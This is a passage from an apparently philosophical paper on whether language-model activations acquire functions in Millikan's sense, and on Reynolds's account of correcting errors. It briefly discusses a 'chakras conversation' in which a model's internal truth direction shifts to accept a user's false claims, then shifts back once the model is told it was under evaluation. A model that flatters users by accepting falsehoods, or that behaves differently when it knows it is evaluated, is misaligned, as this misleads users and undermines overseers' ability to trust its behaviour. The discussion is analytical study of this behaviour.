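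This account also allows for mistakes. Millikan notes that a mechanism sometimes works in abnormal conditions, so its products may be unable to perform the functions they derive from it. A chameleon with damaged skin might turn the wrong colour, but that colour would still be supposed to match the rock. Similarly, a model's state could be in error if it put "apple" next to a word that is far from it on the grid, even though no training text contained that grid.

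A state has a derived function only if the mechanism that produces it normally does its job by producing states of that kind. If the grid is only a by-product of previous-token heads, it has no derived function. Those heads' function is to pass on the previous word, so the function of each state they produce is to record which word came before in this list. Whether the prompt has given the words new content therefore depends on the same evidence about mechanisms and use over which Park and colleagues disagree with their critics.

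In the chakras conversation, a derived function could make the reversed direction correct. If training kept a mechanism because adjusting to the current speaker helped prediction, the states it produces have the function of tracking what this speaker accepts. But preference optimization might have kept the mechanism because it helped the model give accurate answers, in which case a state that marks false claims about chakras as true would be failing. The dispute about training stages therefore remains, but it now concerns the mechanism that adapts to the prompt instead of the states it produces.

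The two explanations differ about the swamp network, which has a trained model's weights by pure chance. It would respond to the word list exactly as the trained model does, but on Millikan's account its new states would have no functions, because its mechanisms have none to pass on. If processing a prompt counted as selection, the swamp network would begin to acquire functions in its first conversation. The claim that selection happens during inference is therefore much stronger than the claim that training prepares a network to adapt.

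### Correcting an answer without changing a function

A user can also change a model's answer by giving it better information. Suppose a model says Sydney is the capital of Australia, the user pastes in a page from the Australian parliament's website, and the model changes its answer to Canberra. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls a system answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what it produces or accepts. Training can give a model inherited answerability if corrections people made to their texts still shape its output. Live answerability requires a current way for a new mismatch to affect the answer.

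The ability to correct an error requires more than such a route. Information about the facts must reach the system, and the system must be able to detect the mismatch. The check must not repeat the original error, and it must be specific enough to show what needs changing. The system must then be able to improve its answer in time. Reynolds applies these conditions to the model together with its prompt, tools and any people who check its work. The model that reads the parliament's page may meet all of them for this question, but the correction lasts only for the conversation. The weights stay the same, so the next user may again get "Sydney".

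The correction gives no reason to think that the state behind the answer has a new function. Saying that the model was wrong about the capital and is now right assumes that the state was about the capital all along. The state's value has changed, but its content, meaning what would make it correct, has stayed the same. Reynolds draws a similar distinction, arguing that a theory of what a model's states refer to does not establish that the model can detect and repair new errors.

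A truth direction can also change without new facts having corrected the model. After the chakras conversation, the user told the model that it had been under evaluation and asked it to review its replies. The direction moved back towards the factual answers, although the user had given no new evidence about chakras. The request seems to have changed the role the model was playing, and it drew on information the model already had. By contrast, the improvement with the parliament's page depends on the model receiving a fact during the conversation.

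Reinforcement learning with a verifier combines correction with selection, because the verifier's scores also change the weights. Reynolds points out that this live check ends with training, although its effects remain. A model trained to do arithmetic correctly still needs access to today's sales figures to add them up. On a selected-effects theory, however, a state that the verifier helped to preserve can keep its function even in a conversation that offers no way to correct it.

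Some systems save notes and load them into later conversations, so a correction can persist after a conversation ends without changing any weights. If users keep the notes that lead to accurate answers and delete the others, the remaining notes persist partly because of their effects. This process is much closer to selection than anything within one forward pass, but it selects among notes rather than activations. The activations a note produces would have to get their functions from the note, the mechanisms that read it, or both.
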